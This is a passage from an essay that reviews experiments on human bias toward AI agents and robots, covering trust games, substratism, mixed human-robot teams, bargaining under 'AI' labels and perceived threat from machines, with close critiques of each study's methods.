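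Among Americans in the second player's role who had predicted that their partner would cooperate, 80 percent then cooperated with a human and 35 percent with an AI agent. The AI agent had already cooperated when they made their choice, so this gap is evidence against the explanation that people cooperate less with machines because they don't expect them to reciprocate.

In Japan the gap was much smaller. Karpus and colleagues describe the exploitation of machines as absent there, but their data don't establish this. Japanese second players still cooperated ten percentage points less with AI agents than with humans. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed across the two games. The data better support the claim that the gap in the trust game was smaller in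 Japan than in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries was too uncertain to draw the same conclusion. The study also defines culture only as country of residence, and the two countries differ in many other ways.

*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) reports a different result in a study of 402 people in the United Kingdom in July 2023. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and earned 70 points for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection and 100 for defecting against a cooperator. After two practice rounds, they saw a label describing each partner as human or a bot, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. They also predicted what each partner would do. The partners did not exist, and software picked their moves at random.

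Overall cooperation was 50.7 percent with humans and 47.8 percent with AI, a difference that could easily be chance, but the reasons for defecting differed. Bazazi and colleagues counted a defection as exploitation if the participant expected the partner to cooperate, and as distrust if the participant expected the partner to defect. Exploitation accounted for 30 percent of defections against humans and 41 percent of those against AI. Combined with the overall defection rates, this means that people exploited humans in about 15 percent of rounds and AI in about 21 percent. They defected out of distrust slightly less often against AI, in about 31 percent of rounds compared with 35 percent. So these participants were a little more willing to take advantage of machines, but they didn't distrust them more. Most of the extra exploitation came from the men, and women cooperated at nearly the same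 rate with both kinds of partner.

Gender labels had a much larger effect than the label "AI". Participants cooperated with 62 percent of the humans labelled female and 39 percent of those labelled male, compared with 55 and 40 percent for AI partners. They therefore cooperated more often with AI partners labelled female than with humans labelled male. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the gender cues made the AI partners seem more human, which could explain why overall cooperation with humans and AI was closer to equal than in earlier studies. They could not test this because they had no condition without gender labels. Their study also differed from the American study in its country, year and repeated rounds.

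In a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, a bot playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma got more cooperation from participants than human players did, but much of this advantage disappeared when participants learned they were playing a machine. This suggests that the label itself affects cooperation. In another early experiment that Zhuang and colleagues describe, people initially cooperated with robots about as much as with humans and came to trust the robots more as the games went on. A fixed dislike of machines would not easily explain these mixed results.

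None of the games so far measures hostility well, because a second player who takes 100 points gains 30 by doing so. If this behaviour carried over to the electricity board from the first section, human members might accept concessions from the AI members and then break their side of the bargain more often than they would with each other. That would harm the AI members and probably the board. But people who cheat for profit can be expected to stop when they no longer gain from it, whereas a hostile bloc would continue even when it lost by doing so. To detect hostility, an experiment has to let people give up something of their own to make a machine worse off, and these experiments did not.

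### Judgments that seem to come from a machine

The effect of the label is easier to separate from money when people rate what machines write. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two versions of GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Some scenarios were moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Another 153 people read the answers and the reasons for them, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

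Participants correctly guessed whether a human or an AI had written an answer 64 percent of the time for the older model and 71 percent for the newer one. When the answers were grouped by actual author, participants preferred the human answers in scenarios without moral stakes and the AI answers in the most personal dilemmas, though the second preference was significant only for the newer model. When the answers were grouped by guessed author, participants agreed less with those they believed an AI had written in all three kinds of scenario.

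Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But participants were guessing whether an AI wrote each answer, and a person who finds an answer repellent may conclude that a machine wrote it because they disagree with it. In the hardest dilemmas, participants tended to think that the AI answers they found acceptable had come from humans, which is consistent with this explanation.

The researchers counter that people were reacting to the presumed author and not to the style, because typos, the length of an answer and the use of "I" affected people's guesses about authorship but were not themselves associated with agreement. However, if typos made readers think of a human author, and that belief made them agree more, answers with typos should have received somewhat more agreement. The effect may have been too small to detect. The simple solution is to show everyone the same texts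 and randomly label them "human" or "AI".

Some of the studies that Garcia and colleagues cite compare ratings with and without the true author's name. In studies of advertising and other persuasive writing, readers who did not know the author often rated AI texts higher than human ones. When researchers revealed the author, the gap narrowed because ratings of the human texts rose, while ratings of the AI texts hardly changed. This looks like favour towards humans without any aversion to AI, the same pattern that most people showed towards an artificial group in Bangkok.

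### Substratism

Another line of research treats the devaluation of AI as a prejudice in its own right. Ali Ladak and colleagues use the word *substratism* for the tendency to give AI systems less moral concern because they are made of "silicon and wires rather than flesh and blood". The term is modelled on words like racism, and the "substrate" is the material that a mind runs on. Their five preregistered studies, summarised in the EASP programme, had 2,129 participants in total. The first study reduced a long list of statements to an eight-item scale, and the next two confirmed that the items measure a single attitude. In the last two, people with higher scores were more likely to put humans and animals before AIs in moral decisions, and the scores also predicted whether people chose to find out about an AI rights charity and its petition.

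Substratism was correlated with feeling threatened by AI, but only weakly or not at all with other prejudices. People can apparently look down on machines without looking down on foreigners, and vice versa, which is weak evidence against the idea that strong partisans would also react most strongly to a human/machine label.

The substratism scale shows that people differ in how much they devalue AI and that these differences predict some choices, but it doesn't by itself show why people devalue AI. Most AI systems that people can imagine differ from humans in more than what they are made of. They may lack feelings, a childhood, a body that can be injured, or anything they want to buy. Someone who scores high on substratism might be reacting to any of these differences and cite biology because it is the most obvious one.

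To test whether people discriminate against a machine because of what it is made of, a researcher has to hold everything else constant. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) attempts this in a study that showed 201 participants a picture of a woman. Half of them read that she was human. The others read that she represented a robot from the near future that would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way" and could pass as human in long conversations. Participants then rated the extent to which she was a living organism and a biological being. The design removes differences in looks and conversation, but a participant may accept that the robot would pass for human and still think that it feels nothing. Whether that belief is a prejudice depends on whether it is wrong, which nobody knows how to check.

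### Which explanation fits?

People might cooperate less with machines for at least four reasons. They might see AI agents as an outgroup, think that money is useless to a machine, or think that a machine has no feelings to hurt. They might also be especially kind to humans and treat everything else neutrally.

The explanation based on money is the simplest, and it accounts for more than people usually recognize. In the games of Karpus and colleagues, the AI agent's points did not benefit anybody, and the researchers did not suggest that they might. An American who took 100 points may have reasoned that sharing would mean giving up 60 cents so that a number in a computer would be 70 instead of 0. If so, it is surprising that 34 percent of Americans shared anyway. Karpus and colleagues also cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its earnings went to another human. But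 group bias could explain that result too, because the human who benefits belongs to the participant's own group. A more informative test would give the AI agent something it could use itself. Zhuang and colleagues, who left it vague what an AI agent would do with its money, suggest that computing resources might suit an AI better. The money explanation would gain support if people gave more when the machine could use what they gave, and group bias would gain support if they didn't.

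The money explanation cannot easily account for the results in Japan, where the points were equally useless but most second players shared them. Perhaps Japanese participants were more likely to imagine a human who would benefit, as Karpus and colleagues speculate, or were more concerned about their reputation.

The explanation based on feelings fits the emotions that participants reported after the games. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner reported an average guilt of 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI agent. Japanese participants felt about as guilty towards AI agents (2.5 on average) as towards humans. Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain. In *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, Pauketat and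 Anthis also build on a common idea in moral psychology, that people give moral concern to whatever they think can have experiences. However, participants reported their guilt after making their choice, and people who have just taken somebody's money have a reason to decide that it did no harm. Karpus and colleagues rightly call the link correlational. An experiment could vary what participants read about the AI agent's capacity to suffer and test whether their choices change.

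If this explanation is right, we would expect people's treatment of machines to change as their beliefs about them change. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report a nationally representative survey from 2023 in which about one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. The rest disagreed or were unsure, so most participants in the games could take the AI agent's points without believing that they had hurt anyone.

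The hardest explanation to test with the existing games is that people favour humans without being averse to AI, because every partner was either human or AI. A 41-point gap between humans and machines could come from kindness to humans, harshness to machines, or both. A partner about whom participants know nothing would be the equivalent of the unattached people in Bangkok, but most people would probably assume that such a partner was human. A program too simple for anybody to call an AI might work better as the neutral case.

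Some results that look like prejudice against machines come from ordinary beliefs about how machines work. In six studies, Roy Schulman and colleagues, also in the EASP programme, found that people change their opinion of an AI faster than their opinion of a human after the same change in performance. This happened when performance improved as well as when it declined, which would not be expected from bias against an outgroup. Participants believed that machines perform more consistently than people, so any change seemed more meaningful. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants the same information about how variable the human and the AI were.

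One finding is harder to explain by what people believe about machines. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht asked people what should happen when an AI does something wrong. In the abstract, people wanted to sanction its creators. But when participants played a trust game with an AI that had committed a violation, they preferred taking tokens away from it to options aimed at reforming or deterring it, even though they knew it would not be aware of the punishment. People who thought only about consequences would have no reason to do this. It looks like the anger people feel towards a person who has cheated them, and it again fits the view that people treat machines as social actors while dealing with them. The same person may therefore blame the company when considering an AI's wrongdoing in the abstract, but blame the AI system when dealing with it directly.

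Even this result is not evidence of group bias, because the AI had done something to deserve a response, and the summary of the study gives no comparison with a human offender. To show a group bias against machines, an experiment would have to find that people punish an AI more than a human for the same offence, or pay it less for the same work, even when the AI can use the money as well as the human can and participants believe both can feel the same things. No experiment described here meets all of these conditions. The games come closest to showing different treatment, but the money was of no use to the machine. The allocation experiment found no difference in how people punished humans and machines for disagreeing, but it did not compare how much each received overall.

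## Can a shared team or culture outweigh the human/machine line?

In the games above, players knew almost nothing about their partner except whether it was human. Outside the laboratory, people and AI systems also share employers, languages and rivals. A hospital's nurses and its diagnostic system, for example, are on the same side when the hospital competes with another for funding. Researchers call membership in such a group cross-cutting, because the group includes members from both sides of another divide.

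Suppose one of the AI members of the electricity board from the first section represents tenants. A human tenant on the board would see it as "them" because it is a machine and as "us" because it wants the same rates. The tenant would see a human who represents the factory owners as "us" because they are both human and as "them" because they want different rates. According to a 2007 review by Crisp and Hewstone, crossing two lines like this can reduce bias between human groups. Part of the reason may be fit, since mixed alliances make the human/machine distinction a worse guide to how members vote. Crossing also leaves fewer people who are outsiders on both lines.

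The tenant could respond in two ways that are easy to confuse. She might treat her AI ally better than the factory owner but worse than a human ally, in which case the shared interest outweighs the human/machine line, but the line still matters to her. Or she might treat both allies alike, in which case the line no longer matters to her.

### Robot teammates and human opponents

Between 2017 and 2020, the psychologist Marlena Fraune and her colleagues published several experiments in which teams of humans and robots competed against each other. The robots were simple and predate today's language models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still the clearest test of a shared team. *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020) reported the last of these experiments, with 81 students at New Mexico State University.

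The students came to the laboratory four at a time. The experimenter randomly divided them into two teams, each with two students and two robots, and gave every student and robot a red or blue armband. The students introduced themselves to each other and their robot teammates. The teams then guessed the prices of items such as a couch or a watch, and the team whose average guess was closer won the round. After each round, one member of the winning team chose how loud a blast of noise each of the eight players would hear.

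The volumes ran from 80 to 135 decibels in steps of 5. The instructions compared the quietest to normal piano practice and the loudest to a live rock band. Each volume could go to only one player, so participants could not treat everybody equally, and sparing one player often meant a louder blast for another. In reality, each student played alone, software simulated the other players' guesses, and nobody heard more than 100 decibels.

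Students gave quieter noise blasts to their own team than to the other team, and quieter blasts to humans than to robots. Team membership had a much larger effect, accounting for 59 percent of the variation in volume left after setting aside the experiment's other factors, compared with 18 percent for the difference between humans and robots. As a result, robot teammates received quieter blasts than human opponents. An earlier experiment with 102 participants found the same order, whether humans were a minority, half or a majority of the team.

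In another of the earlier experiments, participants gave their own team blasts that were on average about 0.8 times as loud as those they gave their opponents. If that experiment used the scale above, the favouritism was very strong, because a person who gave the four lowest volumes to their own team and the next four to their opponents would produce almost exactly this ratio (87.5 against 107.5 decibels).

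The students' ratings of the players in the 2020 experiment seem to follow a different pattern from the noise they assigned. All three ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Player | Dislike (1) to like (7) | Felt part of a group with them | Positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teammate | 6.20 | 5.41 | 4.04 |
| Robot teammate | 5.64 | 4.49 | 3.49 |
| Human opponent | 5.57 | 3.73 | 3.74 |
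| Robot opponent | 5.32 | 3.59 | 3.38 |

Students felt a stronger bond with robot teammates than with human opponents and spared the robots, but they liked the two about equally. A shared team might therefore appear to make little difference on a thermometer-style survey even where it changes how people behave.

Being on the same team also did not narrow the gap between humans and robots. The gap in noise was about the same in both teams, and the gap in liking was larger within the student's own team (0.56 points) than within the other team (0.25). So team membership outweighed the human/machine line but did not remove it. Fraune suggests that the students saw robots as less typical members of their team, and social identity theory predicts that such members get fewer of the benefits of membership.

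Making the robots more humanlike had a small effect. Some students had Nao robots as teammates, which have a head, arms and legs and greeted them in English. The others had disc-shaped iRobots, which resemble robot vacuum cleaners and only beeped. Students treated the Nao robots more like humans, in the noise they gave them and in how much they liked them. But even the iRobot teammates received quieter blasts than human opponents.

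This experiment also bears on the last section's question of whether people treat machines worse because they think machines feel nothing. The experimenter told students that the robots heard much as humans do and found the noise about as unpleasant. Students gave robots louder blasts than humans, but afterwards rated both as having felt about as much pain. These similar ratings do not rule out beliefs about feelings as the reason for the louder blasts. The pain ratings were only about 3.5 out of 7 even for humans, so students may have doubted that the noise hurt anybody. When asked more generally about a player's capacity for pain, pleasure and complex feelings, they rated robot teammates at 3.7 and human teammates at 5.7.

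The design cannot easily separate hostility from favouritism, because giving a teammate a quiet blast left a louder one for somebody else. Participants who only wanted to protect their own team could have used the eight lowest volumes, from 80 to 115 decibels. Anything louder made the game more painful than the rules required, but Fraune compared average volumes, which do not show how often people went above 115 decibels. She reports that students who felt closer to their teammates gave them quieter blasts, while feelings towards opponents did not predict how much noise opponents received. She takes this as a sign that closeness to one's own side drove the results, which agrees with Brewer's view, but the evidence is tentative because the study had only 81 participants.

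The students showed strong favouritism even though they were distributing something unpleasant, whereas participants in most of the experiments that Mummendey and Otten reviewed did not. This is probably because the students were not in minimal groups, but had met their teammates, shared their results and were competing against others.

In *Ties That Bind*, Collins, Fraune and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of contest with Japanese students and compared them with Americans. Participants in both countries favoured their human and robot teammates over the other team, and distinguished more between humans and robots on their own side. This suggests that the effect of a shared team does not depend on how warmly a country already feels about robots. The Japanese students saw the robots as more humanlike and treated them better, which fits with the smaller gap between humans and machines that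 Karpus and colleagues found in the Japanese trust game.

All of these experiments used students and lasted a single session. The robots said little and had no visible influence on whether the team won. Nobody seems to have repeated the contest with language-model teammates that can discuss tactics or argue about the answer. Such a teammate might fit into the team better, or its human teammates might start to compare themselves with it.

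### A shared culture

Unlike a team, a culture need not give people a common goal. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) tested whether shared culture alone could change how people treat machines. They recruited 945 people online, about half in the United States and half in Japan. Each participant played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner, described as either another participant or an autonomous machine. The partner had a virtual face that looked typical of one country or the other.

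Every partner was actually the same program, which defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous choice. Participants could earn 2 to 7 points per round, and each point bought a ticket in a lottery for about $30.

Participants cooperated in 41 percent of rounds with supposedly human partners and 34 percent with machines when the partners' faces suggested another culture. When the faces suggested the participants' own culture, cooperation with humans and machines did not detectably differ. Japanese and American participants behaved alike. De Melo and Terada conclude that a shared culture can offset people's default tendency to treat machines as outsiders.

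The averages support a less hopeful reading, because the gap between humans and machines closed mostly through people cooperating less with humans of their own culture. Cooperation with partners from the same culture was about 37 percent for both humans and machines. Compared with cooperation with partners from another culture, that was about three percentage points higher for machines and about four points lower for humans.

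De Melo and Terada noticed that participants tended to cooperate more with foreign humans, and suggest that some people overcompensate to avoid seeming prejudiced. If so, part of the original gap arose because people overcompensated with foreigners but not with machines. The three-point rise for machines could also be chance, since the margin of error on each average was larger than that. The researchers also analysed the two kinds of pairing separately, and found a gap that was just significant in one (p = 0.042) and absent in the other. This does not prove that the two gaps differ, which they would have had to test directly.

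The partner's facial expressions had a much clearer effect. Some partners showed cooperative expressions, looking happy after both players had cooperated and regretful after taking advantage of the participant. Others showed the reverse. When partners were from another culture, participants cooperated in 45 percent of rounds with those who showed cooperative expressions and 29 percent with the others, a difference more than twice as large as the one between humans and machines. When the expressions were cooperative, the gap between foreign humans and machines was no longer significant.

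The program's moves followed the same rule in every condition, so the faces alone must have changed how people read its intentions. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides argued in 2001 that people use visible categories such as race mainly to guess who is allied with whom. In their experiments, what people said about their willingness to cooperate easily overrode race as a guide to alliances. On this view, the human/machine label would matter most when people have no better clue to who is on their side.

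This is encouraging for mixed groups, but a program loses nothing by displaying regret. Participants had little chance in 20 rounds to learn whether their partner's expressions meant anything. People who had dealt with an AI system for a year would know whether it kept its agreements, and might stop paying attention to its face.

### Shared opinions and opposing parties

Shared opinions may also tie people to machines. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 participants interacted with AI assistants instructed to hold particular opinions and show particular personality traits. Participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them warmer, more competent, more trustworthy and more persuasive. A matching personality made little difference. This fits Wingen's finding that people trust a language model more when its politics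 seem close to theirs. Neither study, as reported, compared a machine that agreed with participants to a human who disagreed, so they show only that shared opinions affect how people judge machines.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes a more direct comparison. Participants chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the opposing political side and a period spent thinking about their own death. The researchers adjusted the length of that period until the two options seemed equally unpleasant. The conversation partner was either a live person from the opposing party or an AI trained to represent a typical member of that side.

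Participants found three minutes with the human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, but three minutes with the AI only as unpleasant as 5.06 minutes. The AI was an outsider both because it was a machine and because it argued for the other side, so if the two biases simply added up, participants should have wanted to avoid it most. In Fraune's experiment, by contrast, robots on the opposing team ranked last.

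The two results are compatible if people avoid political conversations for reasons that apply mainly to humans, such as fear of being judged or starting a quarrel. Klar and colleagues' work on marriage across party lines suggested that some apparent dislike is dread of political talk. People may also direct their dislike of a party at its human members and extend it only partly to a machine that speaks for them. But the AI in this experiment was only a conversation partner and had no power over the participant. People might feel differently about an AI that could vote for the policies it defended.

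### When a teammate helps the other side

A shared team also creates expectations, and people may accept a machine as a teammate only as long as it meets them. This would make cross-cutting ties fragile if AI systems on a mixed team tried to be fair to everybody. Igwe and Durrheim (2024) tested this in *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism*, with two experiments involving 640 South African university students and 240 software agents.

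Eight players at a time were split into two groups of four, supposedly based on a dot-estimation task like Tajfel's but actually at random. In each round, every player gave one token to someone, and everyone could see who had given to whom. The students did not know that some of the players were programs.

In the first experiment, the programs always gave their token to a random member of the other group, and members of that group became less partial to their own side in response. The programs' teammates did not follow their example, rated them as less fair than human teammates, and gave them less. On a measure that corrected for the number of possible recipients, human teammates received 0.82 and the programs 0.52.

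Igwe and Durrheim conclude that the programs strengthened favouritism within their own group. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the loss of support, because the first experiment had no game played only by humans for comparison. Groups with more programs showed more favouritism than the groups opposite them, but this may only be because favouritism fell in the opposite groups as they received more gifts and became more generous.

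The second experiment did include such a game, along with programs that adapted their behaviour. A machine-learning model predicted which members of the other group would return a favour, and each program gave to one of them, or to a teammate if it found none. In practice, the programs sent about 70 percent of their tokens to the other group.

In the games with programs, favouritism fell over the 15 rounds, while it remained high in the all-human games. The programs' teammates no longer withheld tokens from them, and in one condition gave them more than they gave each other. But where only one group contained programs, the fall came mainly from the other group, which had received the programs' gifts. The programs' teammates tolerated this generosity towards outsiders but did not imitate it. The second experiment was also shorter and gave players more tokens at the start, so the change in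 the programs' behaviour may not explain all of the difference from the first.

The students rated the adaptive programs as more human than the humans. The experiments show how machines' behaviour can change relations between groups of people, but they do not test the human/machine line, because no participant knew that machines were taking part. If the students had known, they might have seen a program that gave tokens to the other group as a faulty tool, or as confirmation that machines cannot be loyal. On the electricity board, if an AI member representing the tenants regularly made concessions to the factory owners, it would risk losing its allies for the same reason a human member would, and possibly sooner.

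### Does dealing with machines repeatedly close the gap?

Contact is the best-known remedy for prejudice between human groups. Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that it works best when the groups meet as equals and pursue a common goal. Few experiments have tested this with machines, and many of those used brief exposure or imagined meetings instead of direct interaction.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 participants in the United States bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points, which were worth money. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Each group stayed together for ten rounds, and the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Every player was human and nobody knew their own label, so the labels changed only how others treated a player. This separates the effect of the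 label from the effect of a machine's behaviour.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 percent less per round than players labelled Human (£0.73 versus £0.88). They were included in slightly fewer deals, but most of the gap came from getting a smaller share when they were included. Even when all three players agreed on a split, those labelled AI received about 12 pence less. The gap was nearly twice as large in groups with a human majority as in groups with an AI majority.

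Ten rounds with the same partners did not noticeably shrink the gap. This is discouraging, but the game lasted at most 20 minutes, and every point one player gained was a point the others lost. Allport's conditions of equal standing and a common goal were largely missing. Players labelled AI also could not show unusual reliability, because they were people bargaining like everyone else.

Some groups read that the AI players were acting on behalf of a human, which tied each AI player to the human side. The gap was almost the same (£0.148 per round, compared with £0.160 when the AI was described as independent). Godazgar and colleagues could not quite rule out a difference of the smallest size they had considered meaningful. Still, a human beneficiary should have closed much of the gap if people give machines less only because machines have no use for money.

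Group bias is one remaining explanation. Another is that participants expected an AI to accept less than a human would. In economic theory, a player who cares only about money should accept any offer better than nothing, and people may think of machines as that kind of player. The opening offers fit both explanations. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the human 3.3 points and the AI 2.4.

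The contrast with Fraune's students probably arises because the bargaining game had no opposing team. Fraune's robots helped their teammates against somebody else, whereas every potential ally in the bargaining game was also a competitor for the same 12 points. In both experiments, though, people treated human partners better than machine ones. Human teammates received quieter blasts than robot teammates, and human partners received larger shares than those labelled AI. If this carried over to the electricity board, a human tenant might side with an AI ally against the factory owners and still expect it to settle for less when the tenants divided what they had won.

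## Does feeling threatened by machines unite people or make them more hostile?

In the bargaining game, a player could lose at most a few points to an opponent labelled AI. Outside the laboratory, people fear larger losses to machines, including their jobs, their safety and their sense of being special. Brewer counted threat among the conditions that turn loyalty to one's own group into hostility towards another. But an outside threat can also unite a group, which in this case would be all of humanity.

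### Realistic threat and identity threat

Intergroup threat theory, which goes back to work by the psychologists Stephan and Stephan in 1985, distinguishes two kinds of perceived threat to a group. Realistic threats are to its jobs, resources, safety or power. Identity threats, which the theory calls "symbolic", are to what makes the group distinct or worthy. In 2016, Yogeeswaran and colleagues published a questionnaire that applies both ideas to robots, and several of the experiments below use a version of it. It measures realistic threat with questions about unemployment and human safety, and identity threat with questions about whether robots blur the boundary between humans and machines or undermine human uniqueness.

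An AI member of the electricity board that votes for cheap data-centre power at the expense of households is a realistic threat to them. If it instead always voted with the households but wrote better proposals than any of them, it would take nothing from them, though some residents might still feel that it made human judgement look dispensable. A compromise on rates would reduce the realistic threat but not this identity threat.

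People who feel one kind of threat from AI usually feel the other too. *When the Source Is Artificial* (Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.80 between questionnaire scores for the two. A survey is therefore unlikely to show which kind matters more. An experiment can do better if it raises one and leaves the other unchanged, as the paper's own experiment did unintentionally.

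### A nine-second video

Gabbiadini and colleagues showed 138 people, nearly all of them Italian, a nine-second video of a basketball going through a hoop. They told some participants that a professional video maker had produced it and others that an AI system had. Half saw a flawless clip, which was identical under both labels, and the rest saw a faulty one. In the faulty AI video, the ball passed through the rim in a physically impossible way, while the faulty human video was shaky and pixelated. Participants then reported how they felt about knowing whether a person or an AI had made the video, and how threatening they found AI in general.

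Participants who believed AI had made the video reported stronger negative emotions (2.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.88) and more identity threat (4.20 compared with 3.53, or about half a standard deviation). Their realistic threat, anxiety about dealing with AI and intention to use it did not reliably differ. This makes sense, because a basketball clip threatens few viewers' jobs but does show a machine doing creative work.

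The faults made no detectable difference. If people felt threatened by what AI can do, an obvious blunder should have reassured them. But each of the four versions had only about 35 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The emotion scale also counted a lack of joy or happiness as a negative emotion, so some of the difference may mean only that people enjoyed the AI video less. The researchers also removed 37 of 175 participants who failed a question about who had made the video, so the results cover only people who paid attention to the label or believed it.

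Gabbiadini and colleagues also suggest that the AI label evokes negative emotions and anxiety, which reduce people's intention to use AI. The evidence is weak, since the label did not lower that intention overall and participants answered all the questions in one sitting. Even if the explanation is right, avoiding AI is different from wanting AI systems to lose.

After watching one clip of one AI system, participants rated AI as a whole as more threatening to human uniqueness. Self-categorization theory would predict something like this, because people who have a category in mind see its members as interchangeable. Blame could spread in the same way. If one AI member of the electricity board leaked confidential bids, residents might hold it against the other AI members, even if a different company had built them. The video experiment can't show whether this happens, because the AI had done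 nothing wrong. People also blame human groups for what one member did, so spreading blame would show that people are harsher on machines only if it spread further among AI systems than among comparable humans.

### Redefining what is human

People can respond to an identity threat without doing anything to the machines. In the hut-building study, the children with worse materials than their rivals started to compare something else. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) tested whether people do the same with robots, in three experiments with 920 participants. It used a common distinction between agency, the capacity to think and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Robots have caught up with humans mainly in agency, so people who want to stay distinct could decide that agency was never what made humans distinctive.

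In the first experiment, 240 people on a Chinese survey platform read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, read that robots were still in their infancy, or read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, such as planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans"). The average rating was 4.65 among those who had read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who had read nothing and 5.20 among those who had read about primitive robots.

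A second experiment with 350 people repeated the comparison and added questions about feelings, desires and personality. Reading about capable robots again lowered ratings for agency but didn't change those for feelings. It also made people agree more strongly that the differences between humans and machines were becoming flimsy (5.10 compared with 4.09 out of 7), and this sense of threat statistically explained part of the shift in ratings. A third experiment manipulated the threat and supported the same explanation.

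The weak point is the rating scale, which runs from "robots" to "humans". Someone who has just read that robots plan and communicate well has good reason to rate planning closer to the "robots" end, whether or not they feel threatened. A lower rating may therefore mean that people see agency as less exclusive to humans, not as less important to being human. All the averages in the first experiment were above 4, the middle of the scale, so people still placed agency on the human side. Asking only how important thinking is to being human would have avoided the problem.

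If the interpretation is right, and AI systems ever sought political representation, a public that saw feeling as the core of humanity might care less about how well they reasoned than about whether they could suffer. Seeing humanity this way would protect human identity without requiring anybody to dislike the machines, but it might also give people a reason to exclude them.

Wang (2026), in *Defending Human Identity*, describes a less accommodating response, though so far only in a conference poster abstract that gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. Wang reports ten studies in which zero-sum beliefs (that whatever AI gains, humans must lose) made people more averse to AI by making it seem a greater threat to human identity. People then defended themselves through "competence denial" and "identification refusal", which presumably means that they refused to accept that AI was good at the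 task or to identify with it. The effect was stronger when the AI outperformed humans and when humans and AI shared the task. It was weaker when the task was dangerous, presumably because few people take pride in doing dangerous work.

The abstract gives too little detail to judge how strong the evidence is, but its central claim is relevant to political representation. Humans and AI systems can both gain from many of their dealings, such as those that lead to a better diagnosis or a cheaper product. But seats on a board of fixed size are zero-sum, since every seat for an AI system is one that a human does not get. If Wang is right about the mechanism, a debate about seats would provoke more identity threat than a debate about the quality of AI advice.

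### The case that robots unite humans

A threat to the identity of humans as a whole might reduce prejudice between people. According to the common ingroup identity model, people treat outsiders better once they see themselves and the outsiders as members of a larger group. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, argued that robots could have this effect. For example, Christians and Muslims have different beliefs, but both are flesh and blood, unlike robots. The researchers call a feeling of closeness to all other humans "panhumanism", and report six studies with 3,312 participants.

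The first study found that people who felt more anxious about robots felt slightly less prejudice against other races, religions, sexual orientations and immigrants. Its evidence is the weakest of the six because it is a correlation, and because the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from their scores before the main analysis. This corrects for some people giving higher numbers in general, but it also tends to make the correlations between scores more negative.

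The other five studies were experiments:

- **News articles.** Participants read that robots were taking over more and more jobs, or that robots were a fad.
- **Job ratings.** Participants rated how they would feel about members of other groups as, for example, their doctor, their boss or their child's spouse. Some also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles.
- **Pay.** Participants imagined that they were the treasurer of a future community and divided bonuses among 30 members, whose faces they saw. In some communities, about a quarter of the recipients were robots.
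- **Essays.** Participants wrote about the growing robot workforce, a situation that had made them anxious, or their breakfast.
- **Prompts.** Participants read that robots might soon marry people, take jobs and run for office, or read a neutral introduction.

In four of these experiments, participants who had robots in mind showed less prejudice. Averaged over the studies, the effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26). At that size, if one person who had just thought about robots and one who had not were picked at random, the first would be less prejudiced about 57 percent of the time. The effect was similar across income levels and political groups, and the last experiment found no reliable difference between White, Black and Hispanic Americans.

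The essay experiment was the exception. Participants who wrote about robots counted one more group out of a dozen as part of their own, but they were no less prejudiced on any of three measures. Jackson and colleagues suggest that sorting groups into boxes may have distracted participants from their essays. They still conclude that panhumanism reduces prejudice, because people who felt closer to humanity were less prejudiced. But the experiment shows only that the essay changed panhumanism, while the link between panhumanism and prejudice is a correlation.

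Some of the positive results may also have simpler explanations. A person who has just considered a robot as a son-in-law may rate an immigrant higher by comparison, without feeling any new bond. In the last experiment, the text about robots asked participants to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became common, which comes close to telling them the expected answer.

The pay experiment is harder to explain this way, because a favourable comparison with robots should have raised everybody's pay about equally. Instead, the gap between White and Black recipients shrank from $4.67 to $1.29, on an average bonus of about $100. The smaller gap between White and Asian recipients also shrank, but by an amount that chance could explain. This fits self-categorization theory well, since race is a less useful way to describe a group when some of its members are machines. However,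 the money was imaginary, and participants gave up nothing of their own.

Outside these experiments, people in China who know more about how AI works tend to identify more strongly with humankind relative to their own nation, but people who use more AI products do not. This correlation is weak evidence about how AI affects people's loyalties, because curious or internationally minded people might be more likely both to learn about AI and to identify with humanity.

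### The case that robots divide humans

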